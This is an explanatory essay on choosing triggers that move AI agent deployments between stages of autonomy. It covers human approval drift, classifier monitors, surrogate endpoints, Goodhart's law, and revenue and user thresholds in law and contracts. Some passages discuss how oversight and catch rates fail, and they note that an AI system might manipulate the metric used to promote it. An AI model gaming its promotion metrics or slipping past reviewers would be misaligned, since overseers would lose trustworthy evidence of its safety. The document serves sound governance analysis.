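# Choosing the triggers that move an AI deployment to its next stage of autonomy

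## Stages of autonomy and the triggers between them

An AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that acts through tools, such as by running code, sending messages or moving money. Organisations often deploy an agent in stages. People first approve its actions, later review a sample of its work, and eventually may let it act alone. Driverless cars in California go through similar stages, as does a Utah pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions in three phases. A stage of autonomy is a period of deployment during which the permitted actions and the amount of human checking stay fixed. A trigger is a measurement and the value at which it starts a change from one stage to another.

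A company that receives a thousand invoices a month could move the job of paying them to an agent in four stages. At the suggestion stage, the agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and proposes a payment, which a clerk then makes by hand. At the approval stage, the agent fills in the payment, and the clerk clicks "approve" to send it. At the sampling stage, the agent makes the payments, and the clerk checks fifty of them at the end of the month. At the solo stage, the agent makes the payments, and the company checks them only if a supplier complains.

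The software can be identical at all four stages, which differ in what happens to its mistakes. Suppose the agent handles a thousand invoices a month (its exposure) and gets one in two hundred wrong (its failure rate), for example by paying a forged bill. That means five bad payments a month. At the approval stage, a careful clerk might stop four of the five, a catch rate of 80%. At the sampling stage, the clerk sees one bad payment every four months on average, and only after the money has gone. Expected harm grows with exposure, the failure rate and the share of failures that the checks miss, so moving from approval to sampling multiplies the losses by five even though the agent is no worse than before.

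### Capability, autonomy and scope

Capability is what the agent can do when it tries. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement. Scope is the set of actions it is allowed to take, including which accounts and suppliers it can deal with and how much it can pay. If the company raises the payment limit from $500 to $50,000 but keeps the clerk's approvals, it widens the agent's scope without changing its autonomy. Dropping the approvals for small utility bills raises autonomy while scope stays the same. Either change begins a new stage. Switching to a better model raises capability but changes neither autonomy nor scope. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, similarly separates autonomy from "authority", meaning the agent's permissions to read, write, communicate or spend.

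Engineers have long ranked machines by autonomy. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. Its running example is an agent whose user wants a research report on generative AI in the United States.

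A user acting as an operator plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request, for instance by summarising a page. A collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent and can edit its work or take it over at any moment. With a consultant, the agent leads and asks for preferences and expert advice; the consultant can comment and pause the agent but cannot take over the work. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

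These roles do not fit the invoice example exactly. Feng and colleagues count an agent that must consult its user before each action as having low autonomy, so the clerk who approves every payment is not an "approver" in their scheme. A clerk who reads fifty payments after they are made and a manager who reads none would both be observers. That difference matters a good deal for staged deployment, so the definition of a stage has to include the amount of checking as well as the user's role.

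Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. They hold the model, tools and surroundings of their example agent constant, change only the user's role, and describe a workable version of the agent at every level. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, narrow job. Somebody therefore has to decide to move an agent to its next stage, because a higher benchmark score does not move it automatically.

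They concede that capability influences autonomy, and their proposal for measuring autonomy shows how hard it is to separate the two. An evaluator would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add more human help each round until the agent reaches a chosen score. The level depends on how much help it needed, and an agent that passes alone counts as level five. But how much help an agent needs depends largely on its capability, and the same agent might ship with a setting that makes it ask before every step. This objection weakens the proposed measurement more than the argument about design.

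Autonomy levels of products on the market vary by type. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, places chat agents at levels one to three and browser agents at four or five. Enterprise agents are at level one or two while a customer designs them and at three to five once the customer deploys them, so their autonomy can increase sharply at launch.

### Triggers, thresholds and decision-makers

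A trigger needs something to measure and a threshold, the value that counts as enough. It also needs a decision-maker (a person, office or program) to confirm that the threshold has been met and order the change of stage.

A permissive trigger allows more autonomy or wider use. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) set one for self-driving vehicles in rules announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer tests first with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without a driver, and can then apply for commercial deployment. The threshold for moving on is 50,000 test miles per phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. According to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, applicants must also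 describe their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The DMV reviews the safety case, and may consult outside experts, before deciding whether to grant the permit.

A protective trigger requires more safeguards, a halt or a return to an earlier stage. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has one in its "auto mode", in which the user no longer approves each action. An automated classifier checks the actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. The measurement is the number of blocked actions, and the software makes the decision automatically.

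A single deployment can have both permissive and protective triggers. The World Economic Forum recommends permissive triggers called "promotion gates". The company writes down in advance what evidence would justify more autonomy or authority, and a named risk owner signs off each expansion. The Forum also recommends protective triggers that require the agent to be authorised again after an incident, a change of tools or a change in its behaviour. Permissive triggers do harm when they fire too early, while protective triggers do harm when they fire too late or never.

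### Formal decisions and drift

Stages change by drift as well as by decision, when people check the agent's work less or its scope grows without anyone having concluded that it is ready. At the invoice company, this would happen if a clerk found a setting called "approve all from known suppliers" and switched it on during a busy week.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the interface through which other companies use Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. Among people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the figure rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

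Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method, in which newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that interpretation is right, the catch rate need not fall.

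The same data fit the view that autonomy does not simply follow capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, whereas capability alone would have produced jumps at each new model release. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. That may be true of their capabilities, but it doesn't establish how often they do harm when nobody is watching.

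The optimistic reading is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic notes that some people may only be replacing a default they never wanted, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay, so they may have been more trusting from the start. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. While 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone.

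Users may also interrupt too late. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, each user prompt set off about ten actions on average. Someone who interrupts at the seventh action has already let six through. This is often tolerable in programming, where most mistakes can be undone, but less so for paying an invoice, which is harder to reverse. Of 998,481 agent actions that Anthropic sampled for the February study, nearly half of them in software engineering, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

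Survey evidence suggests that programmers approve some requests out of habit or fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired of clicking.

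*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who gave agents more autonomy compensated in other ways. Those developers also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Overall, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%, so when an agent gains autonomy without a deliberate decision, the stage it reaches may depend more on its user's temperament than on the job. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of seven types of action. The results are self-reported and the sample was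 not representative, but respondents seem to have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about its own users. They approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. About 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

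The company also hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the command in one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous one. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to justify a change to its product. Even if real users do several times better, the 80% catch rate of the careful clerk described at the start looks too high. This kind of drift can sharply lower the catch rate while the stage is still "a human approves every action".

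Anthropic then formally made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, unless the user or an administrator had set another default. Its test was whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That comparison is sensible if that user really is the alternative, but it sets a low standard, which drift toward less careful review had helped lower. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

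### Six candidate triggers

A company or regulator that wants to decide on changes of stage in advance, rather than discover them afterwards, must choose what to measure. There are six main candidates, and each could in principle serve as a permissive or protective trigger.

- Revenue is the money that the system, or the company behind it, brings in over a set period.
- User counts are the number of people or organisations that use the system.
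- Incident-free time is how long the system has run, in days, miles or completed actions, without a recorded harm.
- Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including dangerous things, when it tries.
- Tests of reliability and conduct measure how consistently and predictably a system performs tasks it is able to do, and whether it stays within its instructions while doing them.
- Audit outcomes are the findings of someone who did not build the system and who examines it, or its developer, against stated criteria.

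## When a metric tracks risk

A metric tracks the risk of the next stage if its value rises and falls with the harm the system would do there. Over a month, or any other period, that harm is the product of four quantities:

Expected harm = number of actions × failure rate × (1 − catch rate) × average harm per uncaught failure

An online shop might use an agent to issue 10,000 refunds a month, of which 0.2%, or 20, are harmful. While staff approve each refund and catch 95% of the bad ones, one gets through each month. If the shop switches to spot checks that catch half, ten get through. If it then gives the agent ten times as many refunds to handle, 100 get through. The agent still gets 0.2% wrong, but at an average loss of $80 per bad refund, the shop's monthly loss has risen from $80 to $8,000.

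In practice the terms affect one another. If volume grows tenfold and the staff stays the same, reviewers have a tenth of the time for each refund, so the catch rate would probably fall. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises a safety argument by Google DeepMind for relying too much on human oversight. It says reviewers miss things because they trust the machine's output too readily, tire of alerts, run short of time, or face more output than they can read.

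The same critique points out that failures of AI systems are more likely to share a cause than failures of human employees. If one style of forged receipt fools the refund agent, it will fool the agent every time. The formula gives an average, so its result can look reassuring for a system that does nothing wrong for eleven months and causes a severe loss in the twelfth. A decision-maker who worries about this can set a separate limit on the chance of such a loss.

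### Evidence from the previous stage

The main difficulty with permissive triggers is that they usually rely on evidence from the system's current stage to decide whether it should move to the next. For example, *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI systems plan and run experiments, allows a laboratory to work alone within set limits once it has run without incident, typically for hundreds of successful operations. The laboratory builds that record while a person is watching and can step in.

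Suppose such a laboratory makes a dangerous mistake in one operation out of 100, and the person watching catches 95% of the mistakes. The chance of 300 operations without an incident is then about 86%, compared with about 5% if nobody were watching. A clean record at the supervised stage may therefore be due to the supervisor as much as to the system.

Driving statistics have the same problem. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a system that drives while a person stays ready to take over. The US benchmark is about 0.7 million miles. Companies generally compare their systems with average human driving rather than with similar cars and drivers, which makes the ratio hard to interpret. Even a perfectly matched comparison would only measure how safe the car is with a person supervising, and a permit to operate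 without a driver requires evidence of how safe it is without one.

Records can also attribute a supervisor's work to the system. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose grip starts to slip before a person completes the lift. If the log shows only a successful lift, the robot's failure is recorded as a success, and training on that log can reinforce the bad grip. The paper recommends recording the roles of an intervention separately, since one rescue could otherwise count as safety, as training data and as evidence of autonomy.

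One partial remedy is to log what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it. This gives an estimate of the failure rate itself, provided that reviewers notice the failures. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an agent system for scientific computing, still requires approval for every job the agent submits. Its developers want evidence that an action works reliably without human correction before they stop requiring approval for it, and they expect to get that evidence from logged failures and feedback.

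Another option is to simulate the next stage without its consequences. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes two ways to do this for agents that interpret satellite images after disasters. In a replay test, the agent works through past emergencies, and evaluators compare its output with what human analysts delivered at the time. In shadow mode, it works on live emergencies alongside the analysts, but nobody acts on its output. The paper found no published study that used either method to test such an agent, and concludes that current evidence supports only assistive roles.

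Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, go further and measure the agent and its human checks as one system. In their main example, an agent audits patient records and states how confident it is in each verdict. The hospital accepts confident verdicts automatically and sends the rest to a clinician. If c is the share accepted automatically, a the accuracy on those cases, and h the share of referred cases that the clinician gets right, then:

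Reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

In a comparison of 16 agent systems across 750 cases, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For the agent and human reviewers together to reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much review an agent needs, because an agent needs less when its confidence is low on the cases it gets wrong.

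The value of h may be assumed rather than measured, so Chatrath and colleagues also calculate the lowest value at which the system still meets its target. An organisation can compare that minimum with what its reviewers achieve. Their method can test many review rules on saved runs because the clinician sees a case only after the agent has finished. If a person can interrupt or correct the agent midway, the agent's later actions depend on the review rule, so evaluators have to run or simulate the new rule.

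### Five questions for any trigger

1. Which term of the formula does it measure? A count of payments measures exposure, a test on sample invoices bears on the failure rate, and errors planted to see whether reviewers notice them measure the catch rate. A metric that measures none of the terms needs some other argument for its relevance to risk.
2. Does it describe the next stage? A failure rate may carry over if the work stays the same. A catch rate will not carry over if the next stage removes the people who did the catching.
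3. Does it move before or after harm? Collisions come too late for the people in them. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* recommends also tracking near misses, harsh braking and late manoeuvres. Early warning is especially valuable in a protective trigger, whose purpose is to prevent the harm.
4. Can someone game it? This includes the developer, the staff who operate the system and, possibly, the system itself.
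5. Who reports it? *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent may ask for more authority and produce results that count as evidence, but may not decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The same rule makes sense for a vendor that earns more when its agent is promoted.

### Why correlation is not enough

People often defend a metric by showing that it correlates with safety. Medicine has long experience with this argument, because clinical trials often use surrogate endpoints. These are measurements, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stand in for what patients care about, such as survival. Surrogates let researchers get an answer sooner and with fewer patients.

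The statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate must help predict the outcome, and once you know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction. In other words, the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate. A surrogate fails this standard if the drug also affects survival in a way the surrogate doesn't capture, for example by poisoning the liver while it shrinks the tumour.

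A measurement can meet this standard for some treatments and fail it for others. Prentice noted that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

In deployment, the change of stage corresponds to the treatment. If a metric met the standard, two agents with the same reading would do the same amount of harm per action whether or not a person checked their work. An incident-free record from a supervised stage fails the standard because harm can rise after supervision ends, even though the record up to that day is the same.

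The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a plausible surrogate can mislead badly. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats had a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors reasonably expected them to save lives. More than a quarter of a million Americans a year received the drugs (Fleming and Powers, 2012, *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*).

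The trial began enrolling patients in 1987. According to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, each patient first tried the drugs in an open-label phase. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% and whose runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90% went on to the main trial. Of the 2,309 patients who entered that first phase, 1,727 passed (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The investigators then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already passed the surrogate test.

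After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped that part of the trial and continued with a third drug, moricizine, but had to stop early again because of excess deaths.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment still makes outcomes worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe three ways it can arise, and each has a counterpart in deployment:

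- The treatment may have a direct harmful effect that outweighs its benefit through the surrogate. An update that makes an agent's explanations clearer could cut the number of complaints while also making its bad decisions more persuasive.
- Something unmeasured may influence both surrogate and outcome. Teams with careful managers might have both tidy logs and few accidents, in which case tidying the logs elsewhere would prevent nothing.
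- The benefit on the surrogate and the benefit on the outcome may go to different people. An agent could improve on thousands of routine refunds, which dominate the average, and get worse on the few large ones.

Surrogates can also miss benefits. Fleming and Powers cite a trial in which interferon cut serious infections by 70% in patients with a rare immune disease but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measures researchers had considered using instead. A permissive trigger built on such a measure would have delayed a useful treatment.

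Prentice's standard is too strict for everyday use. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, considers it conceptually important but of limited practical use. Fleming and Powers accept some surrogates where evidence, often from randomised trials, shows that large effects on the surrogate reliably predict effects on patients. One example is blood pressure, for several classes of drugs that lower it. Few organisations will have enough comparable deployments to gather similar evidence, so they will usually have to argue from how the system works, as the doctors did before CAST.

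The choice of surrogate in that case may not have been neutral. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells Bennett Holman's account of a conference that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) organised with drug companies to settle whether approval trials should count deaths or suppressed beats. The companies supported the cardiologist who led the panel, most speakers favoured suppressed beats, and the FDA accepted that measure although several of its staff had doubts. Leefmann assumes, without checking, that Holman's account is correct. If it is, the companies helped to choose the threshold that their products had to meet.

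*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the warning from CAST beyond heart attack survivors to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. Protective triggers can go wrong in the same way when an incident in one kind of deployment halts another that has little in common with it.

### Goodhart's law

A metric that tracks risk today may stop doing so once promotions depend on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms, which often occur together.

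Regressional Goodhart happens because every imperfect measure is partly noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a company tests twenty versions of an agent on 200 tasks each, and every version has a true accuracy of 95%. The best version will typically score between 97% and 98%. If the permissive trigger is 97%, the company will probably promote an agent whose true accuracy is below it.

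Chatrath and colleagues guard against this by choosing the agent's review rule on one set of cases and then testing it, unchanged, on another. To pass, the lower confidence bound must exceed the target. If the rule fails and is changed, it must be tested again on fresh cases.

The damage from such selection depends on the size of the rare, extreme errors in the measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. A company that keeps tuning an agent to a score may therefore be wasting effort or making the agent more dangerous, and it can't tell which from the score alone.

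In extremal Goodhart, a measure works in the range where people studied it and fails outside that range. An agent's error rate on $500 invoices may be a poor guide to its error rate on $50,000 invoices, which attract better forgers. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) reports a mild version from a small pilot of a professional advice agent. When requests moved to a new topic, the average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step fell to 0.770. The pilot shows how an average can hide a local failure, though the exact figures mean little because it used only 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI model as judge.

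Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better.

In deployment, the correction rate (the share of an agent's outputs that a person has to fix) is one metric likely to stop tracking risk. Weber and Taneja's permissive trigger requires a low and falling correction rate and a human's authorisation. They acknowledge that a low rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. A manager who halves reviewers' time per item will see fewer corrections and may conclude that the agent has improved.

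The same weakness affects their protective trigger, which automatically demotes an agent when corrections become frequent. An inattentive reviewer makes few corrections, so the trigger doesn't fire when the company needs it, unless their second signal, the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, sets it off. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors to see whether reviewers notice. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of them, which suggests that this precaution is worthwhile.

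In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals manipulates the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the supposedly historical story of British officials in India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to kill. Similarly, a vendor whose agent had to complete 10,000 payments with an error rate below 0.5% could split each large invoice into ten small payments. The agent would reach 10,000 sooner, and the extra easy successes would lower its error rate. Staff who earn a bonus for incident-free months could simply stop recording small incidents.

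An AI system might also manipulate the measure itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its 2022 experiments too weak to do this but warned that later models might be able to. Against such a system, planted errors and unseen test cases help only if neither the vendor nor the agent can recognise them.

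## Revenue and user counts

Companies already track revenue and user numbers for their investors, so these are the easiest of the six candidates to measure. Lawmakers use them as protective triggers, giving a company extra safety duties once it grows past a certain size. Businesses and investors use them as milestones that release money or rights as a product spreads. Such a milestone can work like a permissive trigger if the people who decide on the next stage also get paid when the company reaches the milestone.

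### Size thresholds in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had "annual gross revenues in excess of $500 million in the preceding calendar year" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

Most of the law's duties apply only above the revenue line, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Developers above the line must also write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If they assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, they must regularly send the state a summary of those assessments.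 A similar law in Illinois adds yearly outside audits.

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" aimed at the developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill. A revenue threshold suits this approach because a company that earns $500 million can afford compliance staff, and a startup can tell from its own accounts that the heavier duties don't apply to it. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

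Revenue from any business counts toward the threshold. A carmaker with $50 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained one frontier model, even if no customer ever used it. A laboratory funded only by investors would not qualify, however capable its model. The threshold therefore measures a company's ability to meet the duties better than it measures how widely its models are used. It also lags revenue growth, because a developer that earned nothing in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would count as large only from January 2029.

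New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators then replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. A laboratory that spends $300 million on computing and earns $50 million would have been a large developer under the old test but is not under the new one.

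Spending on computing gives at least a rough idea of how capable a model might be, so the amended act probably reflects risk less accurately than the original. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change as a narrowing and notes that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers will have to publish safety protocols when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

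The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) bases its threshold on users rather than revenue. It regulates online platforms and search engines, so it covers an AI product only if the product works as one of these. Once a service averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, the European Commission designates it as "very large". The provider must then assess the systemic risks the service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or effects on elections, and take steps to reduce them. It must also undergo a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

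The threshold is set at 45 million users because of exposure: a flaw that annoys people on a small forum can affect an election when a tenth of the EU uses the service. Very large services must repeat the risk assessment every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The pre-launch assessment comes close to governing a change of stage, whereas most of the other duties apply whether or not the service is changing.

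The EU's AI Act (2024) uses user numbers more loosely. It sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, based on criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. These include the model's size, benchmark results, level of autonomy and number of registered end users, though the annex gives no figure for end users. The criteria also include the model's reach, and the annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The developer of a designated model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

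California and New York require both a large model and large revenue, so a company avoids the heavier duties if it stays below either threshold. In the EU, wide use can help bring a model under the rules even if it is below the compute threshold. The EU's approach is safer because it is less likely to miss a risky model, but it gives companies less certainty about whether they are covered.

### The profit definition of AGI

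OpenAI once had an agreement with its investor Microsoft that tied a technical milestone to profit. Under a 2019 clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The contract, which later became public as a trial exhibit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

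In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft added a second definition, "sufficient AGI". Under the reported terms, OpenAI's board had to determine that its systems were capable of generating the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. The systems did not have to have earned the money, although people often summarise the definition as OpenAI making $100 billion in profit. Microsoft also had to approve the method of calculation, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

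The $100 billion figure comes from a report in The Information about documents that OpenAI gave to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes it alongside the companies' public statements. The Decoder gives $92 billion as the amount for Microsoft alone in 2023. Planning documents described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) give the same figure as the return Microsoft was aiming for on its investment of about $13 billion.

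The threshold seems to have come from a financing deal. If the investors had settled for half the return, OpenAI would have needed only half the profit to reach "sufficient AGI", with the same models. Profit is also a poor guide to danger, because an AI system that is very good at placing advertisements might earn $100 billion without being able to do anything catastrophic, while a model that helps someone make a biological weapon might earn nothing.

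In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Before that, OpenAI alone could decide, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so an outside panel was a sensible improvement. But the announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply, and in February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition had not changed.

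The panel's verdict would have had mainly commercial consequences. Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were due to expire in 2030 anyway, and the two companies would have stopped sharing revenue. Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not describe.

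The arrangement lasted six months. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, published in April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies.

The original clause was meant to stop a single profit-driven company from ending up with world-changing technology. The profit definition made that protection depend on whether investors could expect their full return. None of the published terms dealt with how much an AGI system could do without human approval, which a trigger for a stage of autonomy has to settle.

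### Tesla's self-driving milestones

Tesla's 2025 pay award for its chief executive, Elon Musk, is closer to a real deployment. According to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), Musk can earn up to 423.7 million shares in twelve equal parts. For the first part, Tesla has to reach a market value of $2 trillion and any one of twelve operational milestones. Each further part requires a higher market value and one more milestone. Two of the twelve milestones concern self-driving:

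- **10 million active FSD subscriptions**, as a daily average over three consecutive months. Free trials don't count, and neither do subscriptions paid for by Tesla. A one-off purchase of FSD counts, and a person with two subscriptions counts twice.
- **1 million robotaxis in commercial operation**, also as a daily average over three consecutive months. A robotaxi is a vehicle that uses FSD to offer rides without a human driver inside.

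Neither definition includes a crash rate or any other safety test. If each of the million robotaxis drove 100 miles a day, Musk would meet the milestone whether the fleet had about 20 major collisions a day, at the rate reported for Tesla's supervised system (one per 5.1 million miles), or about 140, at the US benchmark rate (one per 0.7 million miles).

The definitions are also vague about human checking. The award describes FSD as offering "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions", so a subscriber who has to watch the road counts as much as one who can sleep. The robotaxi definition excludes a driver in the vehicle but doesn't limit remote staff. A fleet would qualify with one remote supervisor per car or one per thousand cars, though the catch rates could be very different.

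Once Tesla reaches a milestone, it counts permanently under the award. If Tesla ran a million robotaxis for three months and then had to take them all off the road, the milestone would still count.

From September 2028, Musk can also earn shares without meeting the required milestones. An event outside Tesla's control must have seriously harmed its ability to reach a self-driving or robot goal, and the company's average market value must have stayed high enough. The award's examples of such events include government action that restricts FSD or robotaxis, so a regulator that stopped the cars because they were dangerous might help excuse the missing milestone. Tesla's directors would have to judge whether the event was outside the company's control.

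The award's milestones put pressure on whichever permissive triggers Tesla uses, because Musk has a lot of influence over how fast the company expands and a large financial reason to expand quickly. But the award doesn't authorise any car to drive itself, Tesla still needs permits in states such as California, and a run of fatal crashes would probably lower the market value that Musk also needs. Tesla reported 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions for the second quarter of 2026, 56% more than a year earlier. At that rate, it would reach 10 million around the end of 2030.

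### The case for measuring size

There are four arguments for using revenue and user counts as triggers, and each is partly true. Auditors check these figures, they are hard to fake, they track exposure, and they show that customers keep paying for something that works.

Auditors check the yearly accounts of listed companies, and executives can go to prison for falsifying them. Benchmark scores have neither safeguard. User counts get less scrutiny than accounts. Tesla's subscription figures appear in a table marked "unaudited", and under the Digital Services Act platforms count their own users. The count can also depend on how a user is defined. The fashion retailer Zalando had about 83 million monthly users in the EU but argued that only some 31 million should count, because the rest of its business consisted of selling its own stock. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in 2025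 because Zalando could not tell which users had seen other sellers' goods.

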